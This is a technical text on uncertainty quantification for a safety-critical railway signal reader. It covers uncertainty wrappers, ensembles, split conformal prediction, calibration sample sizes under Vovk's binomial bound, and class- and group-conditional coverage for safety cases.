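An uncertainty wrapper leaves the network alone and estimates its error rate from the circumstances. Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced the idea, with traffic signs as their example. A version by Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, shows the steps:

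1. The developers list quality factors, which are measurable conditions that might cause errors. Groß and colleagues used nine, including rain, darkness, backlight and a dirty lens.
2. They run the network on labelled images and note whether each answer is right. A decision tree then splits the images by the quality factors into groups with similar error rates. A domain expert can read the tree and object to it.
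3. They sort a fresh calibration set, representative of real use, into the same groups and merge any group with fewer than 200 images.
4. In each group they count the errors and compute an upper bound on the error rate at a chosen confidence, here 99.9%.
5. In operation, the system measures the quality factors, finds the matching group and reports its bound.

A separate scope model estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended use, for example in the wrong country. Kläs and Sembach assume that every answer outside that scope is wrong. If the group's bound is 1% and the chance of being out of scope is 2%, the reported uncertainty is 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or about 3%.

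Groß and colleagues' network misread 7.9% of images. Voting over successive images of the same sign cut this to 5.6%, and a wrapper that also used the agreement between those readings could bound the error at 0.72% for about two thirds of cases. Groß and colleagues also tried multiplying the uncertainties of successive images as if the errors were independent, as Pai's taxiing formula does. The resulting estimates were highly overconfident.

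The bound depends on how many images are in the group. A group of 200 images with no errors still has a 99.9% upper bound of 3.4%, and reaching the signal reader's 0.05% would take about 13,800 error-free images. The images also need to be independent. Groß and colleagues built their calibration set from 392 recorded series, gave each one 28 simulated weather and lighting settings, and took ten images at a time. Each bound therefore rests on far fewer distinct signs than images. An assessor should ask for the number of separate signals in every group.

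The quality factors also have to explain the errors. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, wrapped networks that sort blood cells and found that extra quality factors brought no improvement for the cell types the networks already classified well. If the signal reader's errors come from an unusual lamp and the tree uses only weather factors, the wrapper will report the average error rate for that weather.

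A tree's estimates also jump at its boundaries. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, give the example of a pedestrian whose distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres. They tried five smoother alternatives for pedestrian detection. The best, a random forest, had a slightly better Brier score than the single tree (0.119 against 0.122). But the tree is clearly the better choice for a safety claim, because its measured overconfidence was below 0.000001, while the forest's was 0.059.

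### Conformal prediction, and a spread as its score

Conformal prediction fixes the error rate first and lets the size of the prediction set vary. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the coverage guarantee holds for a finite amount of data. The stated coverage holds if the calibration and operational cases are exchangeable, so the relevant evidence is the source of the calibration data, the number of independent cases they contain, and the coverage measured in a separate test.

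Unlike conformal prediction, a wrapper takes a single answer and bounds the chance that it is wrong under the present conditions. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper*, compared wrappers, conformal prediction and a method built into the model. The wrapper gave the most reliable uncertainty estimates for single answers, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For prediction sets, a combination of the wrapper and conformal prediction adapted best to difficult cases and kept coverage most consistent across different kinds of case. The developers of the signal reader could also use a wrapper to bound the chance that the prediction set omits the true aspect, with a separate bound for each of rain, darkness and low sun.

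Ensembles and conformal prediction combine just as easily, because the conformal method needs only a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly a candidate answer fits the model's output. El Mekkaoui and colleagues used the error divided by the model's own spread:

s = |y − ŷ| / σ̂.

Here ŷ is the prediction, y is the true value, and σ̂ is the spread, which in their study came from Monte Carlo dropout or from a network that outputs its own variance. The formula works equally well with an ensemble's spread. They computed s for each calibration case, chose q̂ so that about 95% of the scores were at or below it, and reported the interval ŷ ± q̂σ̂.

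Suppose the signal reader's five networks also estimated the distance to the signal, and calibration gave q̂ = 3.1. The interval would be the estimate plus or minus 12 metres on a clear day, with a spread of 4 metres, and plus or minus 47 metres in rain, with a spread of 15 metres. If the spread were a correct standard deviation for bell-shaped errors, q̂ would be about 1.96, so 3.1 means the spread was too small by a factor of about 1.6.

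In the pipeline study, with the best dropout fraction, intervals of two standard deviations covered 93.9% of true values and had an average length of 11.4. The conformal correction raised coverage to 95.3% and the average length to 13.4. It helped more with badly chosen dropout fractions, where it also raised coverage to 95%.

The score has one bad case. If all the networks agree, σ̂ is close to zero and so is the interval, however wrong they are. Azizi, Bodik and colleagues (2025), in *CLEAR*, reduce this problem by adding a separate estimate of the noise in the data. Their interval is

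prediction ± (γ₁ × noise + γ₂ × ensemble spread),

and the data determine both multipliers. Over 17 datasets the intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those from the two components calibrated separately, at the same coverage. In the main experiments the same data set the balance between the terms and the final scale, which weakens the formal guarantee, so a safety case should use the variant that keeps separate data for each.

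The simplest way to combine the ensemble with conformal prediction when choosing among aspects is to average the five networks' probabilities and apply the conformal threshold to the average. With a wrapper to bound the miss rate in each kind of weather, this is a sensible design for the signal reader. It does not replace the test on about 6,000 signals, which is still the direct evidence for the claim.

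| Method | Output | Guarantee | Assumptions | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Rescaled probabilities | None | One correction suits all images; the fitting data resemble operation | Confidence matched accuracy in the conditions tested |
| Deep ensemble | Average probability and a spread | None | Members disagree where the data leave the answer open | High spread caught a measured share of errors |
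| Monte Carlo dropout, Laplace and other approximate posteriors | Average probability and a spread | None once the posterior is approximate | Sound prior, likelihood and approximation | As for an ensemble, if the result survives a sensitivity analysis |
| Uncertainty wrapper | Upper bound on the chance that one answer is wrong | The bound holds for each group at the chosen confidence | Independent, representative calibration cases; accurate readings of the quality factors | In dry daylight, the error rate is at most a stated figure |
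| Conformal prediction | Set or interval | Average coverage of at least 1 − α | Exchangeability | Sets contain the true answer at the stated average rate |
| Conformal prediction with a spread as its score | Interval that widens with the spread | Average coverage of at least 1 − α | Exchangeability; the width is useful only if spread follows error | The stated average rate, with wider intervals for harder cases |

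## Calibrating a conformal predictor with enough data

The signal reader's developers now have to set the conformal threshold for their five-network ensemble and work out how many labelled signals this takes. The usual method is split conformal prediction, which splits the labelled data into a part that trains the model and a part that sets the threshold.

### The algorithm

1. The developers freeze the trained model and collect n labelled images that it has never seen. These form the calibration set.
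2. They choose a nonconformity score. A common choice is s(x, y) = 1 − p̂(y | x), which is one minus the probability that the model gives to aspect y for image x.
3. They compute the score of the true aspect for each calibration image and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. They compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The k-th smallest score becomes the threshold q̂. If k is larger than n, they set q̂ to infinity.
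5. In operation, the prediction set for a new image contains every aspect whose score is at most q̂.

A calibration set of nine images is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the model gave the true aspects of those images probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.62, 0.35 and 0.08. The scores are then 0.02, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.16, 0.23, 0.38, 0.65 and 0.92.

For 80% coverage, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is 0.65 and the set contains every aspect with a probability of at least 0.35. For the rainy image, where medium had a probability of 0.71 and caution 0.24, the set is {medium}, which omits the true aspect, caution. For 90% coverage, k = 9, the threshold rises to 0.92, and the set is {medium, caution}. For 95% coverage, k = ⌈9.5⌉ = 10. There is no tenth score, so the threshold is infinite and the set for every image contains all five aspects.

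With nine calibration images, the predictor can therefore guarantee 95% coverage only by including every label in every prediction set. A finite threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration images, where α is the miscoverage rate. That is 19 images for a 5% rate, 99 for 1%, and 1,999 for the signal reader's 0.05%.

The guarantee holds whichever score is used, but the choice of score affects which images get large sets. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* reports that the score above gives the smallest sets on average but tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones too often. An alternative score adds up the probabilities from the most likely aspect down to and including the true one. On the rainy image, caution would score 0.71 + 0.24 = 0.95.

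### The rank argument

Counting ranks is enough to prove coverage. The new image's true aspect also has a score, which is unknown. If the new image and the nine calibration images are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten scores, from smallest to largest. The prediction set contains the true aspect exactly when the new score is no higher than the eighth smallest calibration score. That happens exactly when the new score is among the eight smallest of the ten, which has probability 8/10.

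With n calibration images the same reasoning gives

P(the set contains the true answer) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α). Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so the coverage is also below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

The n + 1 appears because the new image's score is ranked along with the n calibration scores. Suppose a developer has ten calibration images and a 90% target, and uses the ninth smallest score because nine is 90% of ten. The true coverage is then 9/11, or 82%. The correct rule uses the tenth smallest, which gives 10/11, or 91%.

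We have assumed so far that no two scores are equal, but networks often give many images a probability that rounds to exactly 1, which produces ties. Ties can only raise coverage, which follows from the general facts about ranks under exchangeability in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). Coverage is therefore still at least 1 − α, but it may exceed the upper limit.

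The proof assumes that the developers fixed the model and the score before they looked at the calibration images. If they used those images to choose the best of several trained networks, or to fit the temperature T, the calibration scores would tend to be lower than the scores of new images. A new image's score would then be in the top ranks too often, and coverage would fall below the target.

### Coverage of the one threshold in service

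The probability k/(n + 1) is an average over possible calibration sets, but a train may run for years on a threshold computed from one of them. Kladny and colleagues argue in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* that the marginal theorem suits systems that are recalibrated with fresh data before each round of use. The safety case needs the coverage given the calibration set that the developers used.

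That coverage has a known distribution if the calibration and operational images are independent draws from the same process, which is a stronger condition than exchangeability. Replace each score by its percentile, the share of all scores the process would produce that lie at or below it. The percentiles of independent draws are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the model. The coverage of a threshold is its own percentile, so it is the k-th smallest of n evenly spread random numbers. As the proofs in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) recall, such a number follows a Beta distribution:

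coverage given the calibration set ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The mean of the coverage distribution is k/(n + 1), as the marginal theorem states. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee controls only this mean. The lower tail gives the probability of drawing a calibration set that produces low coverage.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, turned that tail into a bound that needs only the binomial distribution. Let E be the highest miss rate that the claim allows. The threshold's miss rate exceeds E only if the threshold lies below the top share E of all scores, which means that at most n − k of the calibration scores fell in that top share. Each one falls there with probability E, so

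P(miss rate > E) ≤ Σ (n choose i) Eⁱ (1 − E)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to n − k.

If the scores have no ties, the two sides are equal.

For the signal reader, E is 0.0005. With 1,999 calibration signals, k = ⌈2,000 × 0.9995⌉ = 1,999, so the threshold is the largest score and the marginal theorem holds. The sum has a single term, 0.9995¹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37, so the developers have a 37% chance of installing a threshold that misses more than 1 signal in 2,000. They can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 1 in 670. At that rate, the reader and its driver would produce three hazardous events in 100,000 hours, and the target is one.

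To reduce the 37% chance of missing the target to 5%, the developers need 0.9995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 5,990 signals. They also have to set the threshold at the largest score, because the standard formula for k would select the second-largest, which still has a 20% chance of missing the target.

| Calibration signals | Score used as threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the installed threshold misses more than 1 in 2,000 |
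|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | Largest (standard rule) | 0.050% | 37% |
| 5,990 | Second largest (standard rule) | 0.033% | 20% |
| 5,990 | Largest | 0.017% | 5% |
| 9,490 | Second largest | 0.021% | 5% |
| 12,600 | Third largest | 0.024% | 5% |
| 34,000 | Eleventh largest | 0.032% | 5% |

The last four rows give the same confidence, but the extra data let the developers use a lower threshold. This makes the prediction sets smaller and reduces unnecessary slowdowns of the train.

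A single wrong label can also push a threshold at the largest score far too high. Suppose one of the 5,990 signals shows clear but is labelled "stop", and the model gives stop a probability of 0.0001. The threshold becomes 0.9999, and nearly every prediction set in operation contains all five aspects. The developers cannot delete that image after seeing its score, because removing only the calibration cases that look bad breaks the rank argument. They have to check all the labels, by the same procedure, before they compute any scores. A few such labels would have little effect on a threshold at the eleventh largest score.

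Under the standard rule, more data does not lower the chance that the miss rate exceeds its target. With 19,999 signals that chance is 46%, because the Beta distribution is nearly symmetrical around the target. The likely excess does shrink, and the developers can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.079%. A safety case should therefore state an upper limit and its confidence level rather than the nominal α.

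Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which he calls somewhat crude. It requires n to exceed ln(1/δ) / (2E²), where δ is the accepted chance of falling short. For the signal reader, this comes to about 6 million signals, a thousand times the exact figure. An assessor who sees a calibration plan with millions of cases should ask which formula the developers used.

Software can find the right rank. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) describes a correction that takes the target and the confidence as inputs and returns the least conservative threshold that satisfies both. All these figures count separate signals, not images.

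### What happens with small calibration sets

Kladny and colleagues measured how much coverage varies between calibration sets, using photographs of colon tissue. They trained a classifier on 10,000 images of nine tissue types, two of them associated with cancer. They then calibrated it for 90% coverage many times, each time with a separate calibration set, and measured the coverage of each threshold on other images. Averaged over the calibration sets, coverage was above 90%, as the theorem requires. But with 10 images per calibration set, 19% of the thresholds gave less than 85% coverage. The shortfall disappeared only with 200 images per set.

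The Beta distribution predicts this result closely. With 10 calibration images and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest score, so the chance of coverage below 85% is 0.85¹⁰, or 20%. The chance falls to 11% with 50 images and to under 2% with 200. The tissue experiment is therefore mainly a check that the formula describes real data. A developer can use the formula to calculate the risk of low coverage before collecting any calibration data.

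Keeping coverage closer to its target requires many more samples. In *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) calculated sample sizes for a 95% coverage target with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. Keeping coverage within 5 percentage points of the target required 1,047 samples, and keeping it within half a point required 72,347.

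Some engineers cannot collect that much data. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, give the example of a model that predicts stress-related failure in an aircraft structure. The uncertainty matters separately for each region of the aircraft, and costly simulations may supply only a few cases for some regions. Their method replaces the average guarantee with a statement about the coverage of the single predictor that the engineers will use, and they provide open software for it. With plenty of data, the method converges to the standard one. With little data, it still gives a meaningful guarantee, but the intervals are wider because no method can add information that the few cases lack.

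Full conformal prediction instead uses all the labelled data for both fitting and calibration. It pairs each new image with every candidate answer in turn, adds the pair to the data, refits the model and checks how unusual the pair looks. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* notes that with split calibration on few images, a user who asks for 90% coverage may get about 85%, and reports steadier coverage from a version of the full method that needs less computation. This version first discards unlikely answers with a simple conformal predictor, which uses up 0.5 percentage points of the allowed error, and then refits only a light classifier on top of a pretrained network. It takes about 30 milliseconds per image with 1,000 classes. The formal guarantee is still an average, so a safety case that needs a stated confidence in one installed predictor would have to test that predictor.

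### Warning systems tuned on few unsafe examples

Unsafe situations are rare and expensive to collect, so a guarantee that needs only a few of them is useful. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked whether 30 examples are enough to tune a warning system that misses at most 5% of unsafe situations. Their main application is a driver alert. A model predicts where nearby vehicles will go, and the system uses those predictions to compute a safety score, such as the predicted distance to the nearest car. A situation counts as unsafe if the true distance is later below a limit.

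To tune the alert, Luo and colleagues take only the recorded situations that turned out to be unsafe, which makes this a class-specific form of calibration. They compare a new situation's predicted safety score with the scores of those M unsafe examples. The system stays silent only if the new score is higher than nearly all of them. By the rank argument, the chance that an unsafe situation passes without an alert is at most

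ε + 1/(M + 1),

where ε is a setting that the developers choose. For a 5% limit they need more than 19 unsafe examples, and Luo and colleagues found about 30 sufficient for a low rate of false alarms.

The guarantee is marginal, meaning that the chance of a missed alert in any one future unsafe situation is at most 5%, averaged over the examples that the developers might have collected. The installed system can still miss more than 5% of unsafe situations. With 30 examples and a 5% limit, the alert threshold is the highest predicted score among them, so the chance that the installed system misses more than 5% is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 59 examples.

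Luo and colleagues acknowledge the difference. They say that a stronger guarantee, one that holds for a fixed system at a stated confidence, needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε², against 1/ε for theirs. That comparison rests on the same inequality as Vovk's crude formula, which would require about 600 examples. With the exact binomial calculation, the stronger guarantee needs 59 examples instead of about 30, and a developer writing a safety case should nearly always collect the extra examples.

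Missed alerts may also come in clusters. The guarantee requires each test situation to be exchangeable with the calibration examples, but it doesn't require the test situations to be independent of one another. If low sun affects a whole journey, one missed alert makes the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that clustering matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one imminent collision, but matters more to a company with a large fleet, whose point of view a safety case takes.

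In tests on two sets of recorded driving data, with roughly 50 to 70 unsafe examples each, the average rate of missed alerts stayed within the theoretical limit. False alarms were well below 1% on one of them. Luo and colleagues also report the variance of the miss rate over 100 random splits of the data, and take its small size as a sign that failures do not cluster badly. At a target miss rate of 6%, the variance was 0.0014, a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points. At a target of 2%, the standard deviation was 3.1 points, larger than the target. The Beta distribution predicts a standard deviation of about 3.3 points for 50 examples at the 6% target, so the measured variation mostly reflects which examples were drawn for calibration.

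In a second application, a neural network predicted whether a robot's grip on an object would succeed, and the system warned of likely failures. With the miss rate limited to 5%, the system missed 5% of failures and gave false alarms on 11% of successful grips. When Luo and colleagues used random numbers as the score instead of the network's prediction, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 90% and 95%.

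They also prove a limit on what a warning rule can achieve with few examples. Any rule that uses only the ordering of the scores and guarantees a miss rate of ε from T unsafe examples must raise false alarms in at least 1 − (1 + T)ε of safe situations. With 200 examples and the signal reader's miss rate of 0.05%, that is about 90%.

### Why coverage does not bound the probability of an unsafe event

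Several control engineers have used conformal prediction to certify a whole system rather than a prediction. They run the system many times, count the unsafe runs, and quote a conformal guarantee for the next run. Coppola and Mazo showed that this reasoning fails (*On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, 2025). They use "training-conditional conformal prediction" to mean calibration with Vovk's bound, and they name three 2024 papers that misapplied it, by Lin and Bansal, Chilakamarri and colleagues, and Vincent and colleagues.

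Suppose the signal reader's developers simulate 59 train journeys. They score each journey 1 if it contains a hazardous event and 0 otherwise, and set the threshold at the largest score. If all 59 journeys are safe, the threshold is 0 and the prediction set for the next journey is {safe}. Otherwise, the threshold is 1 and the set is {safe, unsafe}. Vovk's bound guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the set has at least 95% coverage.

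Now suppose that 10% of journeys are in fact unsafe. The chance that 59 journeys are all safe is 0.9⁵⁹, or 0.2%. In the other 99.8% of cases the developers get {safe, unsafe}, which covers every possible outcome, so the guarantee holds easily. It therefore gives no reason to think that the probability of an unsafe journey is below 5%.

Coppola and Mazo prove the point with a calibration set of only two runs and a lenient setting, so that the prediction set is {safe} unless both runs were unsafe. Let b be the true probability of an unsafe run and E the allowed miss rate, and suppose b is larger than E. The prediction set then reaches the required coverage only when it contains every outcome, which happens with probability b². The theorem requires this probability to be at least E², so it is satisfied. But a user who saw one safe run and one unsafe run would receive the set {safe} and might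 wrongly conclude that b is at most E.

The mistake is easiest to make after a failure. If one of the 59 journeys was unsafe, the set is vacuous and so useless as evidence. The developers may then be tempted to relax α from 1/60 to 2/60, which brings back the set {safe}, and to read a new limit from Vovk's formula. But the theorem requires them to fix α before they see the data. Dietrich and colleagues worked out a valid correction, which makes the conformal bound hold for every possible number of failures at once by dividing the allowed 5% chance of error among all 60 possibilities. For one unsafe journey in 59, the limit on the unsafe probability is then about 15%.

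A binomial confidence interval needs no such repair because it is valid whatever count the developers observe. The one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, a standard form, is the largest probability at which the observed number of unsafe runs, or fewer, would occur at least 5% of the time. For no unsafe runs in 59, the limit is 5%. For one, it is 7.8%, about half the repaired conformal figure. In Dietrich and colleagues' experiment on an oscillating mechanical system, the gap was smaller but always in the same direction. With 1,500 samples, the average limit was 2.26% by counting and 2.80% by the repaired conformal method. With 15,000, it was 0.73% by counting and 0.84% by the repaired conformal method.

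The error persists partly because the invalid method gives the right number. Relaxing α after one failure and applying Vovk's formula also yields 7.8%, since both calculations invert the same binomial sum. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, use this method for a simulated car that overtakes on a highway. They set α from the number of failures they observed and state that the probability of a safe run follows a Beta distribution. But that probability is a fixed, unknown number, and treating it as random requires a prior. The 5th percentile of their distribution agrees with the Clopper–Pearson limit, so a reviewer can use that value but should ignore the rest of the distribution. Their full ensemble of five models, which chose the safest model again at each step, broke a safety rule in 2 of 50 trials (4%),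 for which the Clopper–Pearson limit is 12%.

Coppola and Mazo's criticism does not apply to a rule that the developers fix beforehand. Suppose the developers will claim that the probability of an unsafe journey is at most 5% only if all 59 journeys are safe. A system with a higher probability would pass less than 5% of the time, so the claim is sound. But this is an ordinary binomial test, and calling it conformal prediction has no benefit and may confuse readers.

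### Choosing between calibrating and counting

Developers should calibrate if the claim is that a prediction set contains the right answer and they can still adjust the threshold that sets its size. They choose the rank from Vovk's bound, for a stated confidence, before they see any scores. If the claim is about how often a finished system does something, such as omitting an aspect, braking needlessly or passing a signal at stop, they should count those events in fresh cases and report the binomial limit.

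The signal reader's developers need to set the threshold on calibration signals, freeze it, and then count events on a separate audit set. Zwart calls this procedure "Calibrate-and-Audit". Counting misses on the calibration signals would be circular, because those signals determined the threshold. The audit can also measure rates that coverage does not determine, such as how often the reader returns a single wrong aspect. The developers have to name these rates in advance, because the stated confidence in the limit on each rate no longer holds if they search for the most favorable limit.

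If the threshold is the largest of 5,990 calibration scores and the audit allows no misses on another 5,990 signals, the reader has a 50% chance of failing the audit even if every assumption holds. By the rank argument, the highest of all 11,980 scores is equally likely to be in the calibration set or the audit set. The developers can raise the chance of passing to 90% by calibrating on about 54,000 signals. They can also set a higher threshold than the calibration data require, which makes the prediction sets larger, or plan a larger audit that tolerates a few misses. An audit of about 15,500 signals with at most 3 misses gives the same 95% confidence.

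They cannot repeat the audit with new signals until the reader passes, because a reader that just fails to meet the target has about a 5% chance of passing each audit, and so nearly a 10% chance of passing at least one of two.

If the developers can label only about 6,000 signals, they have to choose between calibration and an audit. If they already have a threshold from an earlier calibration of the same release, they should use all 6,000 for the audit, which tests the installed system directly. Otherwise, they should use them for calibration, set the threshold to the largest score, and record the missing audit as an assurance deficit.

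## Checking coverage in the cases where errors do harm

Even at the stricter target of 1 miss in 2,000, marginal coverage allows misses to be concentrated on signals at stop. Suppose that 5% of the signals on the line show stop, slightly more than the 4% in the earlier examples. If every miss falls on one of them, the reader misses 0.0005 / 0.05, or 1%, of the signals at stop.

### When the average is enough

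At 20 signals an hour, the train meets one stop signal an hour, so a 1% miss rate on stop signals means one missed stop signal every 100 hours. If the reader's errors fell evenly on all aspects, it would still miss one signal every 100 hours. The derivation of the target counted every miss as hazardous, so in both cases the driver's corrections reduce the hazard to one event in 100,000 hours. Average coverage is therefore enough for a claim about the total frequency of errors if all the errors do equal harm.

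Some misread signals do more harm than others. Suppose an uncorrected miss at a stop signal is ten times as likely to end in a collision as a miss at any other signal. If all the misses fell on stop signals, they would cause about seven times as many collisions as if they were spread evenly, but coverage would be the same. Average coverage is also not enough when the safety case makes a claim about a particular condition, as the signal reader's does about signals at stop.

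Like more frequent rain, a change in the mix of aspects can push the average past its limit. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that coverage no longer met its target after resampling changed only the class proportions in a test set.

*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites applied papers that mistake average coverage for a statement about a single case and describe ordinary conformal sets as "personalized" or "individualized" measures of uncertainty.

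### Why no method covers every single input

An individual guarantee would give 99.95% coverage for each possible image. Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no method can usefully provide this without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

Suppose a method guarantees 99.95% coverage for the exact rainy image in the first example, whatever process produces the images and labels. Suppose also that a second line is identical except that one signal in a billion shows stop and produces exactly this image. A calibration set of 6,000 signals would almost certainly contain no such case, so the developers would collect the same data on both lines and the method would return the same set. On the second line this image always means stop, so the guarantee requires the set to contain stop with a probability of at least 99.95%. The set must then almost always contain stop on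 the first line too. The same argument applies to the other four aspects and to every other image that has practically no chance of occurring twice.

For classification, Vovk showed that the average set must contain at least a share 1 − α of all possible answers. For the signal reader, that is at least 4.9975 of the five aspects, which is vacuous. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* stresses that this happens on every such distribution, including easy ones, because the method must protect against a spike that the data cannot reveal.

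In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) considered a weaker guarantee, which requires coverage only within every group that makes up at least a stated share of cases, such as 5%. Developers can achieve this by reversing the stop-signal calculation. If the overall miss rate is at most 0.05% × 5%, or 1 in 40,000, no group of that size can have a miss rate above 0.05%, even if every miss falls in it. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better for numerical predictions. The signal reader would need a very high threshold, and about 119,800 calibration signals to support a miss rate of 1 in 40,000 with 95% confidence.

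Developers can avoid the impossibility result by choosing a limited number of groups in advance. Each group then has its own calibration cases, and the rank argument applies within it. Developers can also assume that the data vary smoothly from one input to the next, which lets coverage for each input approach the target level as data accumulate. But the safety case would then have to justify that assumption, which could fail if, for example, one faulty lamp makes a stop signal look clear.

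### Calibrating each class separately

Individual coverage is an odd goal for images, because a clear photograph of a signal has only one true answer. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) consider coverage within each class more natural. They calibrated an image classifier for 90% coverage on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Overall coverage was 89.8%, but the prediction sets contained the right answer for only 50.8% of photographs of water jugs, compared with 99.2% of photographs of flamingos.

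Per-class calibration computes a separate threshold for each class, using only the calibration cases that truly belong to that class. The signal reader would include stop in its prediction set if the score for stop was at most the stop threshold, and likewise for caution and the other signals. Vovk tried this on a spam filter with a 5% error target. With one threshold for both classes, the average error rate over eight runs was 3.6% for genuine email and 9.1% for spam. With a separate threshold for each class, both rates were about 5.1%.

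To apply the limit of 1 in 2,000 to signals at stop, the developers need 5,990 calibration signals that all show stop. Signals naturally show stop 5% of the time, so the developers would have to record 5,990 / 0.05 = 119,800 signals, which is more than a year's running for one train.

The other aspects can have looser targets. Clear is the least restrictive aspect, so a prediction set that wrongly omits it can only slow the train, provided that the driver-assistance function treats an empty set as stop. If the developers accept a 1% miss rate for clear signals, they need to test only 299 of them.

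A strict threshold for stop can still cause unnecessary stops at other signals. Suppose the lowest stop probability the network gave to any of the 5,990 stop signals was 0.002, for a signal in fog. Every image with a stop probability of at least 0.002 would then have stop in its set, including the rainy image, where the probability was 0.005. The train would therefore stop at a signal showing caution.

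With many classes, there may be too few examples of each. Ding and colleagues therefore cluster classes whose scores have similar distributions. They use part of the calibration data to form the clusters and the rest to compute a threshold for each cluster. Classes too rare to assign to a cluster get a threshold computed from all classes pooled. The table gives their ImageNet results for a 90% target. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

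| Calibration images per class | One threshold for all | One per class | One per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Gap 5.2, average set 1.9 | Gap 7.7, average set 354 | Gap 4.9, average set 2.5 |
| 50 | Gap 5.3, average set 1.9 | Gap 3.4, average set 5.1 | Gap 3.1, average set 2.6 |
| 75 | Gap 5.2, average set 1.9 | Gap 2.8, average set 4.2 | Gap 2.8, average set 2.7 |

Clustering is a good choice at 90% coverage, but it would not help the signal reader. The guarantee applies to each cluster as a whole, so coverage for one class can fall short by as much as its score distribution differs from those of the other classes in the cluster. If the developers pooled the stop class with the low-speed class, they would have to show that this difference was small compared with 0.05%. Showing this would take far more stop images than calibrating the stop class alone.

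Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (*Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, 2025) studied plant and animal images with up to 8,142 classes, many very rare. They found that existing methods produced either small prediction sets that cover rare classes poorly or extremely large sets. One of their remedies sets each class's threshold between the pooled value and the value for that class alone. It guarantees only overall coverage, so it could not support a claim about a dangerous rare class.

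### Calibrating each group separately

The same method works for groups defined by the input, such as rain, darkness or a type of camera. When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues use the largest threshold of any group the case belongs to. For a signal seen in rain at night, this would be the higher of the rain and night thresholds.

Splitting the data can also make coverage worse. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers in two groups of patients. They chose the highest-risk subgroup for each attribute before looking at coverage. Overall coverage met the intended level, but in 57 of 68 combinations of subgroup, model and prediction target, at least one of the two standard methods (a pooled threshold or one per subgroup) fell short of that level for the subgroup.

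They traced the failures to two causes. The first is that a threshold calibrated on few cases is unreliable. When a subgroup had too few calibration patients for a finite threshold, they used the largest score available, which gives average coverage of n/(n + 1) for n patients, or 80% with four. In one cohort, coverage for patients with two copies of a high-risk gene variant was 95.6% with the pooled threshold and 57.8% with the subgroup's own threshold, against a target of 95%. The second is that some subgroups have more large errors than the population, so the pooled threshold is too low for them however much data the developers collect. Coverage for patients with severe symptoms was 87.5% with the pooled threshold.

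Using the subgroup's own threshold reduced coverage to 72.5%, because there were also too few such patients. Zhong and colleagues raised coverage to 95.0% by reusing data across several splits and never letting the subgroup's band be narrower than the pooled one. This widened the bands. For the signal reader, the equivalent precaution is to use the higher of the pooled and stop-signal thresholds.

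### Collecting rare cases on purpose

The developers could seek out signals at stop instead of recording 119,800 signals, but this changes what they can claim. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) calibrated an animal classifier on mostly dog images and tested it only on birds and cats. A single threshold calibrated on all the classes together could miss its coverage target by a wide margin, while separate thresholds for each class still met their targets.

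Deliberate collection therefore suits a claim about stop signals, but the average over the collected images differs from the average on the line. Suppose half the test images show stop, and the reader misses 0.3% of those and 0.02% of the others. The average miss rate in the test is 0.16%. Weighted by the proportions on the line, it is 0.05 × 0.3% + 0.95 × 0.02%, or 0.034%. The safety case should report the rate for each aspect and state where the weights came from.

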